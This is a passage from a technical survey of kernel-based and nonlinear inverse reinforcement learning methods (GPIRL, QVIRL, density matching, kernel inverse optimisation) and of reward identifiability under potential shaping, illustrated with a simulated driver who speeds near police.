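Their main test, objectworld, is a 32×32 grid scattered with objects that each have an inner and an outer colour. The reward is positive within three cells of outer colour 1 and two cells of outer colour 2, negative within three cells of outer colour 1 alone, and zero elsewhere. All other colours are distractors. The agent steps in one of four directions or stays put, and 30 per cent of the time it moves in a random direction instead.

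Levine and colleagues sampled eight-step demonstrations from the noisy expert defined by the soft Bellman equations and repeated each test on eight random grids. They planned the best policy for each learned reward and measured how much less true reward it earned than the optimal policy. They did both on the training grid and on four new grids with the objects rearranged. This score depends only on the best policy, so the scale of the learned reward does not affect it.

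With 16 or more demonstrations, GPIRL's rewards consistently performed as well as the true reward. Sixteen demonstrations contain only 128 decisions, in a world of 1,024 states. With 32 demonstrations, GPIRL's rewards still performed as well as the true reward as the number of colours rose from 2 to 12.

Maximum entropy IRL with fixed features did worse, even with a prior that favours few non-zero weights. That prior also lets the linear method discard irrelevant colours, so the linear form probably explains most of the remaining gap. FIRL can represent this reward because it builds conjunctions of features, but it assumes an optimal expert, and these demonstrations contained mistakes. Its weaker results are therefore only weak evidence about constructed features in general.

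The highway experiment is the full version of the police-car example. The driver can travel at up to four times the speed of traffic, and the features give the current speed, the lane, and the distances to the nearest vehicles of each type ahead and behind. With discrete features, GPIRL was only modestly better than the other methods on the training highways, but much better on new ones. The other methods had learned rewards that worked for the traffic on the training highways but did not capture the rule linking speed to police. The pattern was similar when people supplied the demonstrations. Levine and colleagues take this as a sign that the noisy-expert model describes human mistakes reasonably well, though a single simulated driving game is weak evidence.

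"Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes" tests GPIRL on tasks that, as the paper acknowledges, were picked to be hard for linear rewards. According to the paper, maximum entropy IRL should do about as well as GPIRL when the designer already knows features that form a linear basis for the reward and uses them. The experiments therefore show the advantage of a kernel when the feature list is inadequate, but not how often feature lists are inadequate.

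### Continuous control and stacked processes

A follow-up compared the two reward classes more directly. Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, fitted a linear reward and a Gaussian process reward using the same likelihood for the demonstrations. They worked with continuous, deterministic tasks, where finding a complete policy is often impractical. They replaced the total reward near a demonstrated path with a quadratic function of the actions, which gives the approximate log-likelihood

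½ gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ log |−H| − constant

where g is the gradient of the total reward with respect to the actions and H is the matrix of second derivatives. Rewards score well if the demonstration lies near a steep peak, with g small and H strongly negative. The expert needs to be only locally optimal, like a driver who takes every turn well on a roundabout route.

In a navigation task, both the linear and Gaussian process versions learned the correct behaviour from a grid of 25 Gaussian features, but the linear version needed fewer demonstrations because those features suited the true reward. On a two-link robot arm, Levine and Koltun then replaced the grid with only the position of the arm's tip. Only the Gaussian process version learned the reward, so its kernel compensated for the poor features.

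They also used the Gaussian process version to imitate human driving styles from sixteen 13-second examples. The learned aggressive driver averaged 158.1 kilometres per hour, compared with 158.2 in held-out human demonstrations, and the learned tailgater averaged 97.5, compared with 115.3. They did not run the linear version on this task. The method needs features with well-defined derivatives, so it is poorly suited to rules with sharp thresholds.

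Relevance weights can rescale or remove features, but they can't combine them into new ones. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process*, Jin, Damianou and colleagues (2015) placed a second Gaussian process between the features and the reward to learn such combinations. They tested it on binary world, a grid of red and blue cells. Each cell's features are the colours of the nine cells in its 3×3 neighbourhood. Its reward is 1 if exactly four of those cells are blue, −1 if exactly five are, and 0 otherwise.

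Changing a single cell can flip this reward from 1 to −1, which is hard to fit with a kernel that treats similar neighbourhoods alike. Over all 512 neighbourhoods, the main effects of the nine colours account for 5 per cent of the reward's squared size, and the interaction of all nine accounts for 49 per cent. With a Gaussian kernel of width 1 on yes-or-no attributes, a nine-way interaction adds about 77,000 times as much squared norm as a main effect of the same size. GPIRL performed satisfactorily on the training grids but much worse than the deeper model on new ones. If an intermediate layer learns something close to the number of blue cells, the reward becomes a simple function of one variable. A designer who thought of counting could add an indicator for each count to a fixed list of features and use a linear reward.

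### Where the reward is unknown

A Gaussian process also gives a variance for the reward at every point. Kanagawa and colleagues show that the standard deviation can be interpreted without probabilities, as the largest error that smallest-norm interpolation can make at that point when the true function has a norm of at most 1. This limit grows in proportion to the norm. The driver's reward has norm 2.84, so the error at the unobserved fourth point, where the standard deviation is 0.63, can be at most 2.84 × 0.63 = 1.79. The actual error was 0.97.

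This variance depends on the locations of the known values, not on the values themselves, so it is only as reliable as the kernel. With a kernel width of 2, the prediction at the fourth point from the same three values is −1.66 with a standard deviation of 0.22, which puts the true value of 0 about 7.5 standard deviations away. Kanagawa and colleagues recommend using the observed values to choose the kernel, for example by maximum likelihood or cross-validation.

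In IRL, the values at the inducing points are also uncertain, because nobody observes them. The driver's demonstrations reveal only the difference in reward between fast and slow in each condition. If each reward has a prior variance of 1 and the Gaussian kernel has width 1, even unlimited demonstrations lower that variance only to 0.80. The driver's preferences are then known exactly, and the remaining variance is uncertainty about changes to the reward that affect both speeds equally. A high variance can therefore mark a reward that more demonstrations of the same kind could never determine.

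GPIRL sets the variance to zero, so it returns one value for each u. Jin and colleagues do the same in their reward layer. Levine and colleagues suggested using the variance to avoid regions where the reward is uncertain and to tell the expert where to give more demonstrations. Good demonstrations rarely visit bad states, so the reward is often uncertain in low-reward regions. Lee, Choi and Oh addressed this by fitting a Gaussian process reward to demonstrations of both what to do and what not to do.

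*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), estimates the full uncertainty on much larger problems. Their method, QVIRL, fits a Gaussian distribution over Q values. A neural network outputs the means, the variances and the inputs to a Gaussian kernel. The Bellman equation then gives each reward as Q(s, a) minus the discounted expected value of the next state. In continuous environments, the prior on rewards is still a Gaussian process.

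Bajgar and colleagues tested QVIRL's uncertainty estimates on 100 random 8×8 gridworlds, with five demonstrations of five steps in each. They compared QVIRL with AVRIL, an earlier fast approximation that keeps only one estimate of the Q values, and with ValueWalk, a slow sampling method used as the reference. Returns are scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the optimal policy scores 100.

| Method | True rewards inside the 90% interval | Return of the policy for the mean reward |
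| --- | --- | --- |
| ValueWalk | 88.8% | 75.4 |
| QVIRL | 90.1% | 70.8 |
| AVRIL | 52.1% | −22.2 |

QVIRL's intervals are almost exactly the right width, while AVRIL's are much too narrow. But the true rewards in these gridworlds came from a Gaussian distribution, so the test gives little evidence about calibration when the prior is wrong.

The uncertainty proved more useful for choosing demonstrations than for acting cautiously. When each method picked the starting states for new demonstrations, QVIRL nearly matched ValueWalk, while AVRIL stopped improving after ten requests. A cautious version of QVIRL's policy maximised the average return over the worst tenth of plausible rewards. This raised that average only from 49.0 to 49.7, well within the margin of error, and the policy's return under the true reward fell from 70.8 to 66.9.

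QVIRL also learned from raw pixels in two Atari games, scoring 19.7 in Pong and 701 in Space Invaders. A strong method without a reward distribution scored 20.0 and 740. Inducing points are hard to use at this scale because they must cover a high-dimensional space densely enough. Bajgar and colleagues instead compare the fitted rewards with the prior on batches of recorded transitions, which adds a weight to tune.

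Linear rewards can have uncertainty estimates too. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes a common approach for reward models that score a language model's answers, in which the reward is a weighted sum of learned features with a Gaussian prior on the weights. This is a Gaussian process with a finite-rank kernel, so it assigns zero variance to any pattern that the features can't express. With only the additive features for speed and police, the weight on speed would settle at 0, as in the earlier fit to the noisy driver. Unlimited demonstrations would also shrink the variance of that weight to 0, so the learner would become certain that the driver doesn't care about speed.

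## Kernel methods that avoid repeated planning

GPIRL and the maximum causal entropy fits re-solve the soft Bellman equations every time the reward changes. Alkır and colleagues did so 80,000 times for a market with only four states. Each solution requires the transition probabilities and repeated passes over every state, action and possible next state. Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2013) describe repeated planning as difficult when there are many states and the dynamics are unknown. They add that acting on a recovered reward requires one more round of planning, as it does for every method that returns a reward.

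### Planning fewer times

One response is to keep the planning but do less of it. Rucker, Watson and colleagues (2020), in *Human Apprenticeship Learning via Kernel-based Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, did this for the mouse-cursor game described earlier, after GPIRL failed to finish in an acceptable time. Their kernel projection method is a version of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm in an RKHS. It takes demonstrations and a simulator, and keeps a running mixture of the policies found so far, whose feature expectation is μ̄. Each round sets the reward to

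r = μ_E − μ̄

which is high where the expert goes more often than the mixture. It then finds a good policy for r by simulated practice, and moves μ̄ to the closest point to μ_E on the line between μ̄ and the new policy's feature expectation. The output is a list of rewards, and Rucker and colleagues kept the one whose policy best matched the expert.

On random grids of 225 states, the method typically lost about 5 per cent more of the optimal value than GPIRL. Its running time stayed near zero as the grids grew, while GPIRL's rose quickly.

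The cursor game was meant to teach people. Rucker and colleagues learned rewards from a strong player, who touched 64 and 58 targets in two games, and a weak one, who touched 20 and 21. They used these rewards to set the points that new players saw. In a first experiment, players whose points came from one of the strong player's rewards touched 35.1 targets on average, against 31.9 in a control group. In a second experiment, with random assignment and nearly twice as many players, players with the same reward averaged 33.4 targets, against 33.1 in the control group. The only statistically significant gain in the second experiment came from a reward learned from the weak player, so the experiments give little reason to think that the rewards captured the strong player's skill.

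### Rewarding what the expert visits

Choi, Lee and colleagues (2016), in *Density Matching Reward Learning*, remove planning from the fit altogether. They assume that an expert spends the most time where the reward is highest. The only input is a set of recorded state-action pairs, with no transition probabilities. From these pairs they estimate a density ρ̂ by centring a small Gaussian bump on each one and averaging the bumps. They then choose the reward with the highest average under that density:

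maximise Σ ρ̂(z) r(z), subject to Σ r(z)² ≤ 1

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the solution is ρ̂ divided by its norm, so the learned reward is the visit density rescaled by a constant.

The kernel version writes the reward as r = Σᵢ αᵢ k(·, zᵢ), with anchors that the designer picks. If m lists the estimated densities at the anchors and K is the matrix of kernel values between them, the problem is to maximise

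αᵀKm − (λ/2) αᵀKα − (β/2) αᵀα

The λ term penalises the RKHS norm and the β term penalises large coefficients. Setting the gradient to zero gives

α = (λK + βI)⁻¹ K m

(Choi and colleagues print this formula with λ and β swapped.) Solving one linear system therefore replaces the gradient ascent. When β = 0, α is m/λ, and the reward is the visit density smoothed by the kernel.

The penalised maximum causal entropy fit returned (μ_E − μ(π))/c, where μ_E is the expert's feature expectation and μ(π) is the fitted policy's. With β = 0 and an anchor at every pair, density matching returns μ_E/λ. Omitting μ(π) avoids planning, but it also removes the correction for places that almost any policy would visit.

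In the driver example with police near half the time, leaving it out does no harm, because a driver who picks speeds at random visits all four situations equally often. On a route with a bottleneck, leaving it out can make the learned goal depend on when the recording stops. Suppose half of the recorded trips end at one shop and half at another, and all of them cross the same bridge just before arriving. Choi and colleagues give later steps more weight, to reduce the influence of where the demonstrations started. With their settings, the last three steps have weights of 0.77, 0.92 and 1. The bridge then gets a total weight of 0.92 per trip and each shop only 0.5, so a planner that can wait anywhere would park on the bridge. If the recordings ran for one more step, with the driver parked at the shop, each shop would get 0.96 and the bridge 0.77, so the planner would park at a shop instead.

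Density matching also has trouble distinguishing dangerous places the expert avoided from harmless places the expert had no reason to visit. When β = 0 and the kernel is Gaussian, the reward is never negative, and both kinds of place get a reward near zero.

Choi and colleagues prove a sample bound for the version without a kernel:

| Σ ρ(z) r̂(z) − Σ ρ(z) r̄(z) | ≤ 3 (r_max − r_min) × d(ρ, ρ̂)

Here ρ is the true density, r̂ is the learned reward, and d is the total variation distance, which is half the summed absolute difference between two distributions. The reward r̄ is what the same method would return if it were given ρ exactly. A second theorem shows that the error shrinks as the density estimate gains bumps, provided the number of samples grows faster than the number of bumps. The theorem's statement appears to swap the symbols for these two numbers. Neither result involves the expert's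 true reward, so neither rules out a mistake like the one with the bridge.

The grid-world tests suit the method's assumption because the expert can stay at a peak in the reward after reaching it. When the reward was nonlinear in the features, density matching outperformed the linear methods, and it outperformed GPIRL when there were fewer than 200 samples. On the larger grid with a linear reward, two linear methods that were given the dynamics did better than density matching. Fitting took less than 150 milliseconds on 1,024 states.

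In a driving simulator, Choi and colleagues recorded 30 demonstrations of each of three styles: safe, fast and tailgating. A controller that planned a short distance ahead then drove using each learned reward. With density matching, it never crashed on the demonstrated roads, while with GPIRL it crashed in 23, 20 and 78 per cent of runs respectively. Steady driving in the middle of a lane is another task in which the expert spends most of the time in desirable states. GPIRL also had to use a coarse grid of 240 states and 9 actions, which may explain part of the gap.

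### Kernel inverse optimisation

Planning is also unnecessary if each decision is treated as a separate problem. *Inverse optimisation* is the general study of inferring an objective from decisions. Chan, Mahmood and Zhu (2021), in *Inverse Optimization*, define it as finding an objective or constraints that make observed decisions optimal, or nearly so. IRL is the case in which the decisions form a sequence. Long, Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Kernel Inverse Optimization*, assume instead that the expert minimises a cost F(s, u) in the current state alone, where the action u is a list of numbers such as the torques at a robot's joints. Their input is N recorded states sᵢ and actions uᵢ, together with any limits on the actions. In the version they tested, the cost is

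F(s, u) = ‖u‖² + 2 f(s) · u

where f is a function in an RKHS that returns one number for each component of the action. They fit f by minimising

(1/N) Σ [ F(sᵢ, uᵢ) − min F(sᵢ, u) ] + c‖f‖²

The bracket is the recorded action's cost minus the cost of the best allowed action. The loss depends on f only at the recorded states, so the ordinary representer theorem applies and no other anchors are needed.

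Long and colleagues solve the dual problem, which they state with an extra matrix for every data point. Eliminating those matrices and rescaling the remaining variables gives an equivalent problem over N allowed actions p₁, …, p_N:

minimise (1/N) Σ ‖pᵢ‖² + (1/cN²) Σ Σ k(sᵢ, sⱼ) (uᵢ − pᵢ) · (uⱼ − pⱼ)

The states enter only through their kernel values. At the solution, pᵢ is the action that the fitted model takes in state sᵢ. In a new state s, the model takes the allowed action closest to

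−f(s) = (1/cN) Σ k(s, sᵢ) (uᵢ − pᵢ)

If the limits on the actions never bind, the bracket in the loss is ‖uᵢ + f(sᵢ)‖², and the method reduces to kernel ridge regression of the expert's actions on the states, a standard way of copying behaviour. When a prediction overshoots a limit, the limit reduces the penalty, and removes it entirely if the expert's action was already at that limit.

The learned cost is therefore closer to a negative Q-function than to a reward. It ranks the actions within a state, and adding any function of the state to it leaves that ranking unchanged. If a driver brakes before a bend, F will be low for braking there whether the driver likes braking or brakes to get through the bend safely.

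The dual has a term for every pair of data points, and solving it directly for 20,000 points took up to 256 gigabytes of memory. Long and colleagues' solver, sequential selection optimisation, updates one block of points at a time and holds the rest fixed. Each block contains the points that most violate the optimality conditions, plus a few chosen at random. The solver starts from the solutions to smaller problems on separate parts of the data. With half the points in each block, 20 rounds brought the objective to within about 0.0001 of its optimum. With 100,000 points, the solver still needed up to 256 gigabytes.

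The method was tested on simulated walking and running robots from D4RL, a collection of recorded data. D4RL scores are scaled so that 100 corresponds to an expert.

| Task | Kernel, 5,000–10,000 samples | Linear features, same samples | Two behaviour-cloning results, 1 million samples | Agent that produced the data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper, expert | 109.9 | 31.8 | 111.5 and 109.0 | 108.5 |
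| Hopper, medium | 50.2 | 20.6 | 30.0 and 29.0 | 47.2 |
| Walker2d, expert | 108.5 | 0.9 | 56.0 and 125.7 | 107.1 |
| Walker2d, medium | 74.6 | 0.0 | 11.4 and 6.6 | 68.1 |
| HalfCheetah, expert | 84.4 | −1.7 | 105.2 and 107.0 | 88.1 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 39.0 | −3.1 | 36.6 and 36.1 | 40.7 |

The kernel makes a large difference here, since two of the three robots barely move with the linear version. The comparison with behaviour cloning is weaker evidence because the cloning scores come from other papers. Long and colleagues also trained on a different slice of the recordings for each task, such as samples 15,000 to 20,000 for Walker2d medium, and could have chosen slices that favoured their method. The scores measure only imitation, so they don't show whether the method recovers a reward.

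### A value function with guaranteed stability

The control-Lyapunov method of *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* learns a value function V(x), which here measures the cost still to come from state x. It requires known dynamics of the form

next state = b(x) + G(x)u

so that b(x) is where the system would drift without any control. A fixed rule then replaces planning:

u = −β G(x)ᵀ ∇V(b(x))

The rule pushes the system downhill on V from the point it would otherwise drift to. The fit chooses V in an RKHS to minimise the squared error in predicting the recorded next states, plus a norm penalty. It also requires V to fall on average at every step until the system reaches a single target state. A function with this property is called a Lyapunov function and guarantees that the system settles at the target. The fit enforces the condition on a grid of states with a safety margin, which guarantees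 that it holds everywhere outside a small neighbourhood of the target. The solution has anchors at the data and the grid points.

They fitted V to 44 points from four human demonstrations of moving to a target while avoiding penalised areas. Simulated paths under the fitted rule reached the target and resembled the demonstrations. In a separate test with a known value function, the contours of V matched the true ones only where there were data. The method does not return a reward, and many different cost functions share the same V. The grid also limits the method to small problems, since ten points per dimension makes 100 points in two dimensions and a million in six.

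### Classification, then regression

A learner can first find a Q-function and then use the Bellman equation to turn it into a reward, as in QVIRL. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Structured Classification* (Klein, Geist and colleagues, 2012) used a classifier to learn the Q-function for fixed-feature rewards. The classifier predicts the expert's action from the state, and its score for each action is a weighted sum of the expert's feature expectations after taking that action. Applying the same weights to the features gives the reward.

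Klein, Piot and colleagues (2013) dropped the fixed features in *A cascaded supervised learning approach to inverse reinforcement learning*. As *Around Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Score-based Classification* explains, their method works with any classifier that scores actions, and treats the scores as Q-values. The Bellman equation converts these into rewards at the recorded transitions, and a regression extends the rewards to other state-action pairs. The method has theoretical guarantees and did well on a car-control problem and a highway simulator, but it needed heuristics when the data contained only the expert's transitions.

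Raising every score in a state by the same amount leaves the classifier's predictions unchanged but alters the reward, so the recovered reward depends partly on which of these equivalent sets of scores training happens to produce. *Difference of Convex Functions Programming Applied to Control with Expert Data* (2016) describes one remedy, which is to favour scores that imply a sparse reward. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), van der Laan, Kallus and Bibaut remove the ambiguity with an explicit normalisation.

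They start from the noisy expert of the soft Bellman equations. The reward log π(a | s) always explains such an expert, because the probabilities add up to 1, which makes V zero everywhere. All the other rewards that explain the same behaviour have the form

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ E[ V(s′) ]

for some function V. To select one of them, the user chooses a reference policy ν and states its average reward g(s) in each state. Averaging the equation over ν gives

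V(s) = g(s) − Σ ν(a | s) log π(a | s) + γ E_ν[ V(s′) ]

This equation is linear and has exactly one bounded solution. It evaluates a fixed policy, so the learner solves it once and does not have to search for a new best policy each time the reward changes.

The first driver in this account sped with probability 0.73 on a clear road and 0.12 near the police, who were nearby 20 per cent of the time. Suppose we know that driving slowly earns 0, so ν always drives slowly and g = 0. The linear equation gives V = 11.00 on a clear road and 9.81 near the police, with a discounted future value of 9.68. The reward for speeding is then log 0.73 + 11.00 − 9.68 = 1 on a clear road and log 0.12 + 9.81 − 9.68 = −2 near the police, which are the true values.

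With real data, a classifier first estimates log π. The second stage learns a function q that satisfies

q(s, a) = log π(a | s) − g(s) + γ E[ Σ ν(a′ | s′) q(s′, a′) ]

The procedure starts from q = 0, computes the right-hand side at each recorded transition using the current q, fits a new q to those values by regression, and repeats. The reward is q(s, a) minus the average of q over ν in that state, plus g(s). The procedure needs recorded transitions but no model of the dynamics.

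Each regression in the second stage could be kernel ridge regression, with no other change to the method. The coefficients would be (K + cI)⁻¹y for targets y. Only y changes between rounds, so the learner could factorise K + cI once and reuse the result. The kernel's preference for smooth functions would apply to q and not directly to the reward. Van der Laan and colleagues tested only neural networks and boosted trees. With the same classifier, switching the regressor from a neural network to boosted trees raised the mean squared error of the reward from 0.37 to 1.07.

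Their guarantee covers general regression classes. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the root-mean-square error in the reward after enough rounds is at most

√(C₁C₂)/(1 − γ) × ( ε + √(d_q/n) + √(d_π/(pn)) )

where n is the number of transitions, and d_q and d_π measure the complexity of the regression and classification classes. For an infinite-dimensional RKHS, a rate based on the kernel's eigenvalues would have to replace the d_q term. The error ε measures how far one round's targets can lie outside the regression class. C₁ is the largest ratio of ν's action probabilities to the expert's, which is 1/0.27 = 3.7 for the driver, and C₂ also accounts for how well the data cover the states that ν would visit.

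The smallest action probability, p, causes problems when the expert is nearly deterministic. A driver who never speeds near the police has log π = −∞ for speeding. Van der Laan and colleagues kept the estimated probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99 in their experiments. With two actions, that would set this driver's gap in log π to log 99, or about 4.6, however strong the driver's actual preference was.

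In three reported comparisons, the new method had a lower mean squared error than DeepPQR, an earlier neural method that requires one action with a known reward and learns its Q-function only from transitions in which the expert took that action. With 200 demonstrations in which that action was rare, the error was 0.91 for the new method and 2.60 for DeepPQR. With 2,500 demonstrations and a more common known-reward action, the errors were closer, at 0.60 and 0.70. With 40 actions, DeepPQR's error went above 4, while the new method's stayed below 0.5.

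The normalisation can also come from data. In a test with 20 actions, van der Laan and colleagues added a separate sample that contained states and noisy rewards but no actions, and used it to estimate the expert's average reward in each state. With 5,000 such trajectories, the error fell from 0.44 to 0.21. Using the true policy and true averages lowered it to 0.10, and the remaining error came from the second stage.

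## What demonstrations can and cannot identify

Van der Laan, Kallus and Bibaut needed a normalisation because many rewards explain the same noisy expert's behaviour. More data cannot remove this ambiguity, because it exists even when the learner knows the expert's policy and the dynamics exactly. The reward class determines how much of it remains.

### All the rewards that fit

The soft Bellman equations define the policy by log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Replacing Q with the immediate reward plus the discounted future value and rearranging gives the form that van der Laan and colleagues started from:

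r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ E[ V(s′) ]

Every reward that explains the policy must therefore have this form, with V as its soft value function. Conversely, suppose we choose any number V(s) for each state and define r by the formula. Then r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] equals log π(a | s) + V(s), and the sum of its exponentials over actions is exp V(s), because the probabilities add up to 1. V therefore solves the soft Bellman equations for r, and since they have only one solution, r produces the policy π. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) gives a slightly longer proof of this result for finite states and actions.

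Two rewards that fit the same policy differ only in V. Writing φ for the first reward's value function minus the second's, the second reward equals the first plus

γ E[ φ(s′) ] − φ(s)

This is called potential shaping, and φ is the potential. In the discounted sum of shaping terms along any trajectory, each γφ(s′) cancels against the −φ(s) of the next step, leaving only −φ(s₀). This term depends on the starting state, not on the agent's actions, so shaping changes the value of every policy by the same amount.

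Cao and colleagues also count dimensions. A reward has |S||A| unknown values. The policy provides |S|(|A| − 1) independent numbers, since the probabilities in each state sum to 1. That leaves |S| free numbers, one for the value V of each state. The driver example has two states and two actions, so demonstrations fix two of the reward's four dimensions and leave two free. In the average-reward games of Alkır and colleagues, values are defined only up to a constant, which removes one free number, but the unknown average reward per step adds one back, so the count is again |S|.

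Economists reached the same conclusion earlier. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) traces it to Magnac and Thesmar's 2002 work on dynamic discrete choice, where people maximise a reward plus a random private shock to each option. With a standard shock distribution, that model has the same equations as the noisy-expert model. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to general state and action spaces, where rewards can also differ on any set of situations that the expert has zero probability of reaching.

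### When a list of features gives one answer

A fixed-feature class contains only some of the rewards that fit the demonstrations, and may contain just one. Two weight vectors fit the same behaviour if and only if their rewards differ by a shaping term. So the weights are identifiable if no non-zero reward in the class is a shaping term.

Linear algebra can check this. Let Φ be the matrix with one row per state-action pair and one column per feature, and let B be the matrix that turns a potential φ into its shaping term. If none of the k features is redundant, the weights are identifiable exactly when

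rank [ Φ  B ] = k + |S|

A constant potential produces a constant reward, so a constant reward is always a shaping term. If the features can represent a constant, the highest possible rank is k + |S| − 1, and reaching it makes the reward unique up to a constant. The matrix has |S||A| rows, so a class can meet the rank condition only if it has at most |S|(|A| − 1) features, or one more if it includes constants. The rank condition is the single-expert version of one that Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) prove for two experts in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

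To illustrate the condition, suppose the driver's speed can affect whether police are near at the next step. On a clear road, that probability is 0.5 at either speed. Near a police car, it is 0.75 if the driver goes slowly and 0.25 if the driver speeds. The driver still earns 1 for speeding on a clear road, −1 for speeding near the police and 0 for driving slowly, with γ = 0.9. The noisy driver now speeds 73 per cent of the time on a clear road and 38 per cent near the police. Let the potential be 0 on a clear road and −4.44 near the police.

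| Situation | Chance of police at next step | True reward | Shaped reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear, fast | 0.5 | 1 | −1 |
| Clear, slow | 0.5 | 0 | −2 |
| Police near, fast | 0.25 | −1 | 2.44 |
| Police near, slow | 0.75 | 0 | 1.44 |

The shaped reward is additive. It equals −2, plus 1 for driving fast, plus 3.44 for being near the police. It describes a driver who always enjoys speed and loves police cars, and who slows down beside them to stay longer. On this road, this imaginary driver chooses each action with exactly the same probability as the real one.

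The additive class has three features (a constant, speed and police), and on this road the rank is 4, which equals 3 + 2 − 1. A learner with this class would therefore find a wrong reward that has a perfect likelihood and is unique up to a constant. Adding the product fast × near puts the true reward in the class, but the condition then requires a rank of 5. The matrix has only four rows, so the weights are no longer identifiable. Only the misspecified class gives a unique answer here, so uniqueness is not evidence that an answer is right.

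The error shows up on the earlier road, where police were near half the time whatever the driver did. The additive reward predicts speeding near the police 73 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for the real driver. A planner that maximised the additive reward would always drive fast and get a true return of 0, compared with 5 for the best policy.

A class with only the features fast and fast × near contains the true reward and passes the test on any road. Every reward in it gives 0 for driving slowly, which is enough to determine V, as it was for van der Laan and colleagues. Kang reports that economists call an action with a known reward an anchor action. In a well-known model of bus maintenance, the anchor action is replacing the engine, because the researcher knows its cost. Kang calls the assumption of a known reward a normalisation and not a restriction, since it can accommodate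 any behaviour. That is true on the demonstrated road, but if the driver actually dislikes being near the police at any speed, setting the slow reward to 0 moves part of that dislike into the reward for speeding, and a planner using the resulting reward can choose badly on another road.

### What a kernel leaves open

A Gaussian kernel can represent any reward on a finite set of state-action pairs, so its RKHS contains every shaped version of the true reward. Restricting the reward to this RKHS therefore does not reduce the ambiguity about which reward is the true one.

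Anahtarci and colleagues acknowledge that several rewards in the RKHS may explain the same demonstrations, and they use the maximum causal entropy principle to resolve the ambiguity. But that principle is a way to choose among policies, and here the matching constraints already leave only one, so all of that policy's shaped rewards remain possible.

What does choose among them is the norm. Of all the rewards that fit a policy, one has the smallest RKHS norm, and a fit with a very small norm penalty returns approximately that one. Gradient ascent from r = 0 also reaches it, with no penalty at all, if it converges. Each step follows the expert's feature expectation minus the model's, whose inner product with a shaping term is the difference between the expert's and the model's expected totals of that term. Both totals equal −E[φ(s₀)], so the inner product is zero. The search never moves in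 the direction of any shaping term, and a reward orthogonal to all of them has the smallest norm in its family. (With the extra state multipliers that Anahtarci and colleagues use, the same argument applies to a slightly different kernel, which adds 1 to the similarity of any two pairs that share a state.)

The choice of reward depends on the kernel. The table shows the smallest-norm reward for the driver on the new road, at three widths of the Gaussian kernel. All five rewards in the table explain the demonstrated behaviour perfectly. The last column gives the speeding each predicts on the earlier road, where speed had no effect on the police.

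| Reward | Speeding minus slowing, near police | Police near minus clear, averaged over speeds | Predicted speeding near police on the earlier road |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True reward | −1 | −1 | 27% |
| Smallest norm, width 0.5 | −0.48 | 0.16 | 38% |
| Smallest norm, width 1 | −0.31 | 0.53 | 42% |
| Smallest norm, width 2 | 0.11 | 1.47 | 53% |
| Additive reward | 1 | 3.44 | 73% |

A wider kernel penalizes interactions more heavily, so the smallest-norm reward attributes more of the slowing to a liking for police cars. As the width grows without limit, this reward approaches the additive one. At width 2, the immediate reward for speeding near the police is already positive, and a planner using this reward on the earlier road would always speed. The likelihood is the same at every width, so the demonstrations can't help choose the width here. A designer who picked a wide kernel because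 smooth rewards seemed plausible would have unknowingly decided how the car behaves around police on other roads.

### The level of the reward

Adding a constant to every reward is the simplest kind of shaping, and behaviour carries no information about that constant. A Gaussian kernel on a continuous domain nevertheless fixes it. As noted earlier, the kernel's RKHS on an interval contains no constant function except 0. If the RKHS contains a reward r, it therefore contains no r + c with c ≠ 0, since their difference would be a constant in the space. In effect, the kernel sets the level of the reward by the convention that a situation far from every anchor point is worth 0. On a finite set of points, the RKHS does contain the constants, but they add to the norm, so a penalised fit also selects a particular level.

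*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of IRL for travel behaviour, notes that adding a constant to every reward is harmless only when the length of an episode is fixed or otherwise controlled. Suppose a driver who speeds on clear road and slows near the police earns 1 or 0 at each step. Subtracting 1.5 from every reward does not change the best behaviour on a trip of fixed length. But if the driver can end the trip and earn 0 from then on, it becomes best to stop at once, because every shifted reward is negative. Someone who learns a reward from fixed-length recordings and uses it in a machine that can stop at any time should therefore set the constant deliberately.

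When actions are continuous, such as the choice of an exact speed, a Gaussian RKHS on states and actions also excludes every nonzero function of the state alone. Such a function is constant across actions at any fixed state, and the RKHS contains no nonzero constants. If actions do not affect the next state, every shaping term is a function of the state alone, so the class contains at most one reward for each policy. This uniqueness matters little in practice. Because the Gaussian kernel is universal, the class still contains close approximations to every continuous shaped version of the reward, and they produce almost the same behaviour.

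### Shaping on a new road

Shaping has a reputation for being safe in any environment, which seems to contradict the police example. The explanation lies in what the reward may depend on. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell considered rewards that can depend on the next state as well. Adding γφ(s′) − φ(s) to such a reward preserves the optimal policies under any dynamics, because the terms telescope along every trajectory. A reward r(s, a) can hold only the average of γφ(s′) over next states, and a learner computes that average from the demonstrated dynamics. On a new road,

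γ E_old[φ(s′)] − φ(s) = ( γ E_new[φ(s′)] − φ(s) ) + γ ( E_old[φ(s′)] − E_new[φ(s′)] )

The first bracket is proper shaping for the new road and does no harm. The last term is a real change to the reward.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that, when rewards depend on the next state, a noisy expert's policy determines the reward up to potential shaping and "S′-redistribution", which moves reward between possible next states without changing its average. Neither change affects the ranking of policies in the demonstrated environment, so the ambiguity is harmless for imitating or improving on the expert there. An optimal expert reveals less, because in all but the most trivial environments two rewards can share the same optimal policies and still rank the other policies differently.

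Their results on transfer show that if the new dynamics differ even slightly from the old ones, the rewards that explain any given behaviour include some that disagree about the new environment by the maximum amount on their scale. The same is true if the discount factor changes, unless actions have no effect on the next state.

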